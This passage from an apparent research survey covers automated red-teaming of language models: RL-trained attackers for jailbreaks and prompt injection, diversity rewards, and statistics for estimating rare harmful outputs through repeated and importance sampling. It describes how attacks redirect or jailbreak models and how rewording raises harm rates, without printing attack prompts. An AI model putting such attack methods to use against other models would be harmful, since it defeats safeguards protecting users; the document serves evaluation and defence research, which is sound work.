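A search also needs the judge's scores to vary. GRPO learns only from score differences within a group, so a group in which every attack fails provides no learning signal. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, 85% of groups of 16 contain no successes. In Tava's first study, about 4% of attacks succeeded early in training, and 39% of groups provided a learning signal. By the end, about 40% of attacks succeeded, and 89% of groups provided a signal.

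Low diversity in the target makes this worse. Suppose a target complies with prompt A in 5% of its samples and with prompt B in 0.1%. If a search draws 20 replies to each prompt (the next section covers how many to draw), the chance of getting at least one compliance is 64% for A and 2% for B. If training sharpens the target by squaring its probabilities and rescaling them, those chances fall to 5% and almost zero. The target has become safer on prompt A, but the search now yields much less evidence that A is the better place to look.

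One remedy is to score more than the target's reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues also have the judge rate the attack prompt, for instance on whether it sticks to the assigned goal. Two attacks can then get different rewards even if the target refuses both in the same words.

Each of the two collapses can also worsen the other. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page redirect a model that reads it. Against a strongly defended target, nearly every attack failed. The attacker then overfitted to the few that succeeded, and its token entropy collapsed before it found an attack that worked broadly. GRPO's scoring helps explain this, because a lone success in a group gets an extreme score, as a lone dissenting answer does in majority-vote training. The update then strongly reinforces everything in that attack, including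 features that had nothing to do with its success.

Yin and colleagues modified GRPO by adding a bonus for token entropy that grows when successes are scarce and by giving rare successes extra weight. The table shows the success rate of a single attempt against the defended target, averaged over 13 benchmarks.

| Attacker training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 5% |
| Extra weight on successes only | 9% |
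| Entropy bonus only | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

Standard GRPO already includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which might seem enough to keep an attacker diverse. Yin and colleagues argue that it is not, because the penalty has two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_0)$$

Reducing the first part raises the attacker's entropy. The second part, the cross-entropy, is large when the attacker writes text that the starting model $\pi_0$ would rarely write. Reducing it pulls the attacker back towards $\pi_0$, a general-purpose model that has learned little about attacking. This helps when developers want a chatbot to stay close to a well-behaved original, but an attacker has to move away from its starting point to find anything new.

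Suppose two attack strategies work equally well, but the starting model uses one 9% of the time and the other 1%. Under the optimal-policy formula with the KL penalty, they keep that 9-to-1 ratio. If an entropy bonus replaces the penalty, equally successful attacks get equal probability, regardless of how often the starting model used them. But the bonus also makes gibberish more likely, because a vast number of possible texts are gibberish. Yin and colleagues therefore switch it off once token entropy exceeds a cap.

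Yin and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with the bonus, and this change alone raised the success rate from 5% to 57% in the table above. The comparison does not separate the effect of removing the penalty from the effect of adding the bonus, and it measures success rather than diversity. Tava's attackers became less diverse even with the penalty in place, but its coefficient of 0.005 is weak. A stronger penalty might have preserved more of the original diversity, though it would probably also have made the attacker less successful.

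### Rewards for diversity

Researchers tried to make red-teaming more varied before these studies. Curiosity-driven red-teaming adds a reward for novelty. Quality-diversity methods, such as Rainbow Teaming, keep the best attack found in each of many categories, so successful attacks in one category do not displace those in others. *Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model* withholds the reward for prompts that the search has already found. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) first generates a varied set of goals and then trains an attacker to reach them.

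Rewarding diversity can make training unstable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), training collapsed when a diversity reward was added to the settings that had worked best without it. With other settings, the reward made successful attacks more varied. It slightly reduced success on the kinds of task used in training but increased it on other kinds.

The attacker can also earn a diversity reward without finding anything new. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined two trained attackers for prompt injection, PISmith and the earlier RL-Hammer. RL-Hammer's developers had tried rewarding attacks for sharing few words with other attacks or for having distant embeddings, and found that the attacker could satisfy these rewards by rewording one strategy or adding irrelevant text.

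He and colleagues instead reward new strategies. A language model first describes how each successful attack redirects the target, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm then breaks these descriptions down into a small dictionary of recurring components. For each new attack, another model rates how fully the components already in the dictionary explain it, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling. The additional reward is

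$$\text{success} \times (1 - \text{explained})$$

A successful attack receives a reward of 0.1 if the dictionary explains it at 0.9, and 0.8 if the dictionary explains it at 0.2. A failed attack receives no reward. The software periodically rebuilds the dictionary and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't gain by reusing an earlier strategy.

To test whether this helps, He and colleagues trained targets on the attacks each method had found, then tried three new kinds of attack on them. The table gives the success rate of the most effective new attack, so a lower rate means a more robust target. In the supervised version, the target learned to imitate its own behaviour on clean inputs.

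| Target and its training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

During the search, PISmith broke the original Qwen3-4B on 69% of the training tasks, while RL-Hammer broke it on only 33%. Yet training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The test used only 40 tasks, so each task counts for 2.5 percentage points, and three of the four differences amount to one or two tasks. Only the first row gives much support to the claim that a more successful attacker can be worse for training a defence.

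The case for PIPETTE is stronger. Training on its attacks produced the best defence in every row, beating the better of the other two methods by three to six tasks. It also had the highest success rate during the search, so it did not give up success for breadth. PIPETTE supplied more attacks to train on (8,299 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 7,132 from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer), which may account for some of its lead. But PISmith also supplied more than RL-Hammer, and its attacks did not consistently produce a better defence.

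### Which kind of diversity to measure

Variety in wording is the easiest kind to measure but the least informative for red-teaming. In Tava's second study, attacks for the same behaviour shared very few three-word sequences, and the overlap barely changed during training. Meanwhile, the average distance between the attacks' embeddings fell by almost half in two of the three runs. A developer who tracked only word overlap would have seen almost no loss of diversity.

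Embedding distance is better, but it also responds to things that don't matter. Tava found that it responds to length, and he and his colleagues argue that task-specific details, such as email addresses, can dominate the comparison, so two attacks that use the same strategy may appear far apart. The overall distance also doesn't show what kind of variety remains. At the end of Tava's first study, run 1 had retained 0.64 of its original spread and run 3 0.62, but the largest family of strategies accounted for 79% of successful attacks in run 1 and only 32% in run 3.

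Counting strategies addresses that problem but can miss narrowing within a family. In one of Tava's runs, the mix of families became more even, going from the equivalent of 2.5 equally common families to 3.6, even as the average distance between attacks from the same family on the same behaviour fell from 0.208 to 0.130. The count also depends on the list of families. Tava assigned each attack to the nearest of seven descriptions, and every successful attack in the tabulated windows matched one closely enough to get its label. An eighth strategy could therefore be missed if it resembled one of the seven.

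PIPETTE's dictionary doesn't need a fixed list, but it relies on a language model's ratings, which He and colleagues did not check against human judgements. They also scored how well the strategies found so far explained a set of unseen attacks. For PISmith, this score sometimes drifted downwards as the collection grew, even though true coverage can't fall when a search only adds attacks. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may have dominated the dictionary, in which case the score partly reflects how often strategies recur.

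Coverage of failure types matters most for oversight, but whether it rose or fell depends on what counts as a type. Tava gave the attacker each of 26 harmful behaviours as a goal. Before training, the attacker elicited between 4 and 6 of them within eight attempts, and afterwards it elicited all 26. If a type is a harmful request that the target will carry out, coverage rose to 100% even as the attacks became more alike. If a type is a separate weakness in the target, coverage may have fallen, but Tava's data are not enough to tell. Assigning goals protects coverage of harmful requests, but only for harms that someone thought to list.

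*PIPETTE* compares trained defences, which is a way to test whether attacks cover separate weaknesses without naming each one. If a set of attacks covers many weaknesses, a target trained on it should resist attacks it has never seen. This test takes much more work than counting strategies, and its result depends on how the target learns. With the same PIPETTE attacks, Qwen3-4B still failed on 20% of tasks after reinforcement learning but on only 2.5% after supervised training.

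## What repeated samples reveal about harm rates

Automated red-teaming can show that a model fails, but a developer also needs to know how often it fails. To estimate this, an evaluator draws several outputs for each of many prompts, has a judge mark each output as harmful or harmless, and reports the harmful share. The estimate's precision depends on the number of independent observations. When a model nearly always behaves the same way on a given prompt, thousands of outputs can give an estimate only as precise as a few hundred independent ones would.

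### How many independent outputs a sample is worth

The per-prompt harm probability, $p_i$, is the chance that one sampled output to prompt $i$ is harmful. The average harm rate, $p$, is the mean of $p_i$ over the population of prompts that interests the evaluator. If a harmful verdict counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, a single verdict on a randomly chosen prompt has variance $p(1-p)$. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of an evaluation score into a part that comes from the choice of question and a part that comes from sampling the answer. For harm verdicts, the split is

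$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

Two outputs to the same prompt have the same $p_i$ and otherwise vary independently, so the covariance of their verdicts is $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$. Dividing this by the variance of a single verdict gives the intraclass correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{p(1-p)}$$

It is 0 if every prompt has the same harm probability, and 1 if each prompt yields only harmful outputs or only harmless ones.

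Suppose an evaluator draws $m$ samples for each of $k$ prompts. Each output is correlated with the $m-1$ others from its prompt, which multiplies the variance of the harmful share by $1+(m-1)\rho$. The effective sample size is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

| Design | Outputs drawn | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 20 samples each | 4,000 | 1,380 | 220 |
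| 200 prompts, 40 samples each | 8,000 | 1,630 | 220 |
| 400 prompts, 20 samples each | 8,000 | 2,760 | 440 |
| 4,000 prompts, 1 sample each | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Samples from $k$ prompts never carry more information than $k/\rho$ independent outputs, however many samples the evaluator draws. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives the same limit for models that rate one item repeatedly. In its data, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

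Measured correlations between repeated samples vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied how often models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 at 20 samples per prompt, so 2,400 outputs carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for 16 models on programming problems at a temperature of 0.3. At temperature 0, repeats add almost no information. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, warns that counting its near-identical runs as independent would inflate the sample from 225 items to 6,750 and make standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

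None of these studies measured harm, but *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports enough data to calculate a lower bound on the correlation for unsafe outputs. Broadwater and Broadwater sampled 150 outputs for each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. Qwen 2.5 7B gave an unsafe output 7.54% of the time. If every prompt had that probability, nearly all would have produced at least one unsafe output, but only 27% did. Unsafe outputs must therefore be concentrated on some prompts, which implies a correlation of at least about 0.2. For Gemma 3n E4B, whose average rate was 0.63%, the same calculation gives at least 0.1.

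Training that reduces output diversity can raise the correlation between outputs from the same prompt without changing the average harm rate. Suppose a model gives harmful outputs half the time on 40 of 200 prompts and never on the rest. The average rate is 10%, the correlation is 0.44, and 20 samples per prompt, or 4,000 outputs, give as much information about the average rate as about 420 independent outputs. If training then makes 20 of those 40 prompts always produce harm and the other 20 never do so, the average is still 10%, but the correlation rises to 1 and the 4,000 outputs give only as much information as 200 independent ones.

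### When to add prompts and when to add samples

An evaluator who wants the average rate and can generate a fixed number of outputs should draw one per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this rule for its own statistic, and the formula for effective sample size gives the same answer, since any repetition lowers $n_{\text{eff}}$ when $\rho$ is above zero. The rule assumes that new prompts cost nothing. If a new prompt costs $c$ times as much as an output, a formula from Zhou and colleagues gives the best number of samples per prompt:

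$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,c}$$

If paying someone to write and check a prompt costs 100 times as much as generating an output, the evaluator should draw about 30 samples per prompt when the correlation between outputs from the same prompt is 0.1, and about 3 when it is 0.9.

The benefit of extra samples also shrinks quickly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) considers a case where the per-prompt probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the correlation between samples from the same prompt one third. A second sample per prompt cuts the variance of the average by a third, four samples cut it by half, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

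These rules apply when the prompts stand for a larger population. If the evaluator cares only about one fixed list, such as 50 specific requests for weapons instructions, sampling error comes only from variation among outputs to the same prompt, and more samples can make it as small as desired. A narrow policy is then easy to measure, because one or two outputs per prompt reveal nearly everything. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all outputs as independent made the typical confidence interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for a fixed list.

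Repeated sampling is most useful for finding which prompts can produce unsafe outputs. In Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment, Qwen's average unsafe rate was 7.50% with five samples per prompt and 7.54% in a separate run with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe output rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma, the average stayed at 0.63% while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290.

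A sensible alternative to sampling every prompt so deeply is to sample many prompts a few times each, then resample the ones most similar to those that failed. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-sample results and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of this ranking contained 25% of the prompts on which Qwen later failed and 19% of those on which Gemma did, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. For Qwen, choosing prompts that resembled known failures worked almost as well as using the classifier.

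Some of the newly found failures may be mistakes by the judge. Broadwater and Broadwater's automated judge agreed with a human rater on 80% of 200 outputs. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, and each prompt is sampled 150 times, it will flag at least one output for 14% of the prompts whose outputs are all harmless. These false alarms raise the count of failing prompts much more than the average rate, because one is enough to add a prompt to the count.

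### A small risk on every prompt

A model's outputs can be very similar in text even when their harm verdicts are uncorrelated. Suppose that, for every prompt, a model gives the same word-for-word refusal with probability 0.999 and a harmful answer otherwise. Every prompt then has the same harm probability, so $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ and the intraclass correlation are both zero. Another sample from the same prompt is therefore as informative about the harm rate as a sample from a new prompt. With 200 prompts and 20 samples each, the chance of seeing at least one harmful output is 98%.

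Now suppose that one prompt in a thousand always produces a harmful answer and the rest never do. The average harm rate is still 0.1%, but the correlation is 1. The same 4,000 outputs reveal the problem only if the 200 prompts include a bad one, and the chance of that is 18%.

More generally, the intraclass correlation can't exceed the highest per-prompt harm probability. If the largest $p_i$ is $p_{\max}$, the variance of the $p_i$ is at most $p(p_{\max}-p)$, and dividing by $p(1-p)$ gives at most $p_{\max}$. When no prompt has more than a 1% chance of harm, 20 samples from each of 200 prompts give as much information about the harm rate as at least 3,360 independent outputs. Repeated sampling can therefore still be informative about rare harm when a model's ordinary outputs have low diversity. Repeated samples become uninformative when harm is nearly certain on a few prompts and nearly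 impossible on the rest.

An evaluator who has seen no harmful outputs can't tell which of these situations applies, because the correlation can't be estimated when every verdict is the same. Measuring how similar the refusals are would not help.

### What a clean result rules out

If each output has probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance that $n$ independent outputs are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. A test with no harmful outputs therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the harm rate. This is called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If none of them produces a harmful output, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

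When an evaluator samples each prompt repeatedly and finds no harmful outputs, the upper bound on the harm rate depends on how correlated the outputs from the same prompt are, which is unknown. If 4,000 clean outputs from 200 prompts are independent, the upper bound is 0.075%. If each prompt produces either only harmful outputs or only clean ones, the outputs count as 200 observations, and the bound is 1.5%. The 1.5% bound holds whatever the correlation is, as long as the evaluator drew the prompts at random from the population of interest. A clean result on benchmark prompts does not bound a deployed model's harm rate unless those prompts resemble the ones its users will send.

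An upper bound can be correct and still do little to show that a model is safe. Kaur therefore asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief from a harm rate of $p$ to a rate half as high. The odds of the higher rate change by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

For 520 clean outputs, this divides the odds by about 14 if $p$ is 1%, but only reduces them to 77% of their previous value if $p$ is 0.1%. The table shows how many clean, independent outputs it takes to halve the odds.

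| Higher harm rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean outputs needed | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |

Kaur assumes that no feasible benchmark has more than 100,000 independent trials. Under that assumption, even a perfect result fails to halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for harms this rare.

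This boundary depends on how many samples are feasible. Broadwater and Broadwater drew 854,100 outputs from each of two models, and Angell and colleagues, whose study the next section describes, drew up to 10,000 samples per prompt. If harm were equally likely on every prompt, 854,100 harmless outputs would move Kaur's boundary to about one in 600,000. If each prompt always or never produced harm, those outputs would count as only 5,694 trials, one per prompt, and the boundary would be about one in 4,100. How harm is spread across prompts can therefore matter more than the number of outputs.

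A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones needs far fewer trials. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. The same reduction takes about 4,400 clean outputs when the higher harm rate is 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 90% of safe models, a failure would leave the odds unchanged, so a high attack success rate alone does not make a failed attack reassuring.

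Published safety reports often leave out the numbers needed for these calculations. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful, a rate of 0.2% to 1.2% per response.

### Studies that resample safety prompts

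*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how consistently models refuse harmful requests across repeated samples. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests had responses with different labels.

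Part of this instability comes from the labels. When Larsen merged partial compliance with one of the other two categories, the average share of requests with mixed labels fell from 25% to between 11% and 18%. The judge also labeled identical responses inconsistently. For Qwen 2.5, 154 requests each produced five identical responses at temperature 0, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those requests. Copyright requests were especially unstable. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of them fell below Larsen's stability threshold, compared with 22% of hacking requests.

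Higher temperatures made labels less consistent. The share of requests whose labels differed across the five seeds was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. But more variation in the labels did not mean more harm, since full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that this may be because the responses became less coherent.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label from all 20 responses 92.5% of the time, and Larsen recommends drawing at least three. That advice suits an evaluator who wants to know the model's usual behaviour, but a majority label is a poor guide to harm. If the model refuses a request 70% of the time, the majority label is a refusal, yet ten attempts would produce at least one non-refusal 97% of the time. Twenty responses can also miss substantial risks. If each response to a request has a 3% chance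 of being harmful, there is a 54% chance that none of the 20 will be.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) sampled more deeply, testing four models on about 90 prompts from AIRBench, with 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. A second paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports the same design, models and calibration results, so the two should count as one study. The second paper gives the number of prompts as about 225, but both papers describe five prompts per category, and the 18 categories listed in the fuller paper would make 90.

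Broadwater mainly argues that models that look alike after a few samples can prove very different after many. On a standard test with three samples per prompt, Gemma 3n scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, where 1 is perfectly safe. With 100 samples per prompt, 5.4% of Gemma's outputs were harmful, compared with 1.3% of GPT-OSS's.

This contrast probably comes from differences in how the two tests scored or combined outputs, not from deeper sampling. The scoring rule gives 1 for a safe output, 0.5 for a failure to refuse clearly, and 0 for a harmful or incoherent output. Under this rule, the labels on the 100-sample outputs imply average scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Three samples of the same prompts at the same temperature should give almost the same averages. The gap between the models also depends on how failure is defined. Gemma failed 4 times as often as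 GPT-OSS when only harmful outputs counted, 11 times as often when unclear refusals counted too, and 2.5 times as often when incoherent text was also included.

The second paper also states that the average failure probability rises with the number of samples before levelling off. Extra samples make an average more precise, but they don't raise its expected value. They raise the number of prompts with at least one observed failure. In the later experiment by Broadwater and Broadwater, that number rose while the average hardly moved.

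Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much this kind of count depends on the judge. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, without any attack. A language model judge found at least one successful response for 50% of the requests, although it had found none when each request was sent once. The share was 80% with a trained classifier and 100% with a check that only looked for refusal phrases, partly because that check accepted incoherent text. An informal manual review found a share of about 42%. Repeated sampling clearly revealed harmful responses that a single attempt had missed, but choosing the worst of 100 outputs also gives a judge 100 chances to make a mistake.

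### Why failures keep appearing

For any one prompt, the chance of seeing no harmful output in $k$ tries, $(1-p_i)^k$, shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. Averages over many prompts often shrink much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this in earlier data from repeated attempts to make commercial and open models comply with 159 harmful requests. For most models, the average success rate after $k$ attempts followed a power law in this form:

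$$-\log(\text{average success rate}) \approx a k^{-b}$$

Once most requests have succeeded, the left side is almost equal to the share that have not. Cutting that share to a tenth takes ten times as many attempts if $b = 1$ and a hundred times as many if $b = 0.5$.

The power law arises because harm probabilities differ between prompts. Prompts with high probabilities produce harm early, and those that remain have ever lower probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if the density of prompts with probability $p_i$ is proportional to $p_i^{\,b-1}$ near zero. They also prove the converse, under mild conditions. Llama 3 8B was the exception in their data. Its curve fell faster than a power law because every request produced harm within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the decline.

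A prompt with no chance of producing harm would eventually make the curve level off. But no finite sample can distinguish such a prompt from one with a very small probability of harm, so a forecast far beyond the data depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of harm probabilities near zero.

Sharpening a policy lowers the exponent. The table shows, for each of three sets of prompts, the share of prompts that have produced no harmful output after a given number of tries. In the last column, sharpening squares the probabilities of harmful and harmless behaviour on each prompt and rescales them to sum to one.

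| Tries per prompt | Every prompt at 5% | Spread evenly from 0% to 10% | Same spread, sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 62% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 10% | 72% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 1% | 27% |

Sharpening cuts the average harm rate from 5% to about 0.4%, so the model is much safer in ordinary use. But squaring small probabilities also halves the exponent, from 1 to 0.5. After 1,000 tries per prompt, an evaluator would find harmful outputs for 99% of prompts with the original model but only 73% with the sharpened one, even though every prompt that could produce a harmful output before sharpening still can.

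## Estimating harms too rare to sample directly

If each output has probability $p$ of being harmful, the standard error of the harmful share among $n$ independent outputs, as a fraction of $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

If a harm occurs once in 10,000 outputs, estimating its rate with a relative error of 30% requires sampling about 110,000 outputs to a single prompt, of which only about 11 will be harmful. If it occurs once in a million, the same precision requires about 11 million outputs. Such rare harms still matter. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that heavy use makes events that nobody saw during development likely to occur after release.

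Researchers have tried to estimate the rates of rare harms with far fewer outputs than direct sampling would require. Some sample from a different model and correct for the difference, while others use the model's own probabilities or extrapolate from more common harms. A low-entropy policy affects some of these methods more than others, depending mainly on whether they require observing a harmful output.

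### Sampling from a substitute model

Importance sampling draws outputs from a substitute model that misbehaves more often than the target, the model under evaluation. It then weights each harmful output by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the substitute. If $\pi$ is the target, $q$ is the substitute, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate from $n$ outputs to prompt $x$ is

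$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Suppose the target can refuse a request or give one of two harmful answers, A and B.

| Output | Probability under target | Probability under substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | not counted |
| A | 0.00008 | 0.3 | 0.00027 |
| B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

A typical sample of 100 outputs from the substitute includes 30 of A and 20 of B. Their weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 100 gives the correct harm rate of 0.0001. Estimating this rate with a 30% relative error takes about 15 outputs from the substitute, compared with 110,000 from the target.

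The method requires a substitute that can produce every harmful output the target can. If the substitute never produced B, the estimate would settle at 0.00008, a fifth too low, and more samples would not correct it. If it produced B once in 10,000 outputs, each B would have a weight of 0.2. About 99% of batches of 100 would then contain no B and give estimates around 20% too low, while a batch with one B would give an estimate about 21 times the true value. The average over many batches would be right, but an evaluator usually has only one batch.

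Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in fairly general conditions the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the two distributions. For rare events, *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives the condition as roughly

$$n \gg e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_h \,\|\, q)}$$

where $\pi_h$ is the target's distribution over harmful outputs alone. The right-hand side is about 2 for the substitute in the example. For plain sampling, where $q$ is the target itself, it is $1/p$, or 10,000.

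A good match is harder to achieve for long outputs, because an output's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that modest mismatches at each token can make the weights highly variable. If each token adds 0.05 nats of divergence, the threshold for a 200-token answer is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 samples.

### Ten thousand outputs per request

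Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how much harm goes undetected when only one output is checked per request. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five safety-trained models, without trying to trick the models into complying. For each request, they compared one greedy output, generated by taking the most likely token at every step, with 10,000 outputs sampled at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one output a judge model rated harmful.

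| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed the safety ranking. With few samples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order changed after 1,000 samples per request.

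As in the earlier studies that resampled safety prompts, some of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes. Importance sampling can't correct these, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the target's outputs, whether or not they are harmful.

Angell and colleagues then drew 1,000 outputs per request from an altered copy of each target that was more likely to misbehave. The reweighted estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 samples drawn directly from the target. In separate tests of flattery and invented facts, they report that importance sampling needed a twentieth as many samples as direct sampling, and that its advantage was largest when the misbehaviour was rarest.

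However, the agreement check left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harm, which made up 26% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The check therefore did not test the method on the rarest harms, where it would be most useful. The reference figures were also noisy near the bottom of the range, where a single harmful output in 10,000 determined the estimate.

Ordinary rewording of a request often changed the estimated harm probability by several orders of magnitude. Another language model wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated harm probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording.

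Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording, so Angell and colleagues also took 100 requests and drew 100 plain samples each for the original wording and the worst rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful output was higher for the worst rewording than for the original, rising from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. A tiny harm probability for one wording is therefore poor evidence that the request is safe when worded differently.

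### When the two models barely overlap

A substitute that misbehaves more often doesn't always give a better estimate. Angell and colleagues found that stronger alterations made the copy's outputs more harmful on average but also moved it further from the target, which made the estimates more variable. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the version that best matched the target's harmful outputs, and this version had the lowest error for every target.

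Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested the same method against their own alternative in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* and got less encouraging results. They gave each method 1,024 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B or its substitute and averaged the results over five runs. The reference rates come from 10,000 plain samples.

| Kind of request | Reference harm rate | Importance sampling estimate | Error | Effective sample size | Error of their alternative |
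|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 31% | 5.9 | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 44% | 4.7 | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% | 1.0 | 26% |

An effective sample size of 1.0 means the estimate depended on essentially one harmful output. The substitute may have been a poor choice, since it produced harmful outputs only 0.4% to 2.3% of the time, about as often as the target. These harms are also too common to test how well either method estimates rare ones. The average of five plain samples of the same size would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28%, so neither method clearly improved on plain sampling.

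A test on stories from a very small model involved a much rarer harm, with a reference rate of about 1.2 in 100,000. Although importance sampling produced toxic stories 45% of the time, its estimates were unstable. The average over 40 runs was 35% too high, and the standard deviation between runs was more than twice the average estimate.

Liu and colleagues also tested the coverage requirement. They built a substitute for one definition of a toxic story, then reused its outputs to estimate the rate of toxic stories under broader definitions. The error grew from 3% under the original definition to 20%, 36% and 58% as the definition widened, because the substitute seldom produced the newly included stories.

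These experiments show that mismatch makes the estimate worse, but they don't compare a target before and after training that lowered its entropy, so we have to infer the effect of such training from the formula. If training made A and B in the first example 100 times rarer and the substitute stayed the same, every weight would fall by a factor of 100 and the relative error would not change. Plain sampling would need 100 times as many outputs. In this case, lower entropy makes importance sampling more valuable.

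The estimate is less reliable if training also narrows the wording of the harmful outputs. Suppose the target gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 outputs, always in the same words. The substitute gives harmful answers half the time, but spreads them evenly over 1,000 wordings, one of which is the target's. Each output from the substitute then has a 0.05% chance of matching the target's wording, and a batch of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing no match. A batch with no match gives an estimate of zero, even though about 500 of its outputs are harmful.

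Liu and colleagues propose an alternative, weighted ensemble sampling, which avoids the mismatch by drawing only from the target. It generates many outputs at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished texts by signs of where they are heading. It then copies texts in the rare groups and drops some in the common ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is right on average for any grouping, but poor grouping makes it less precise. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones for reaching successive levels of severity.

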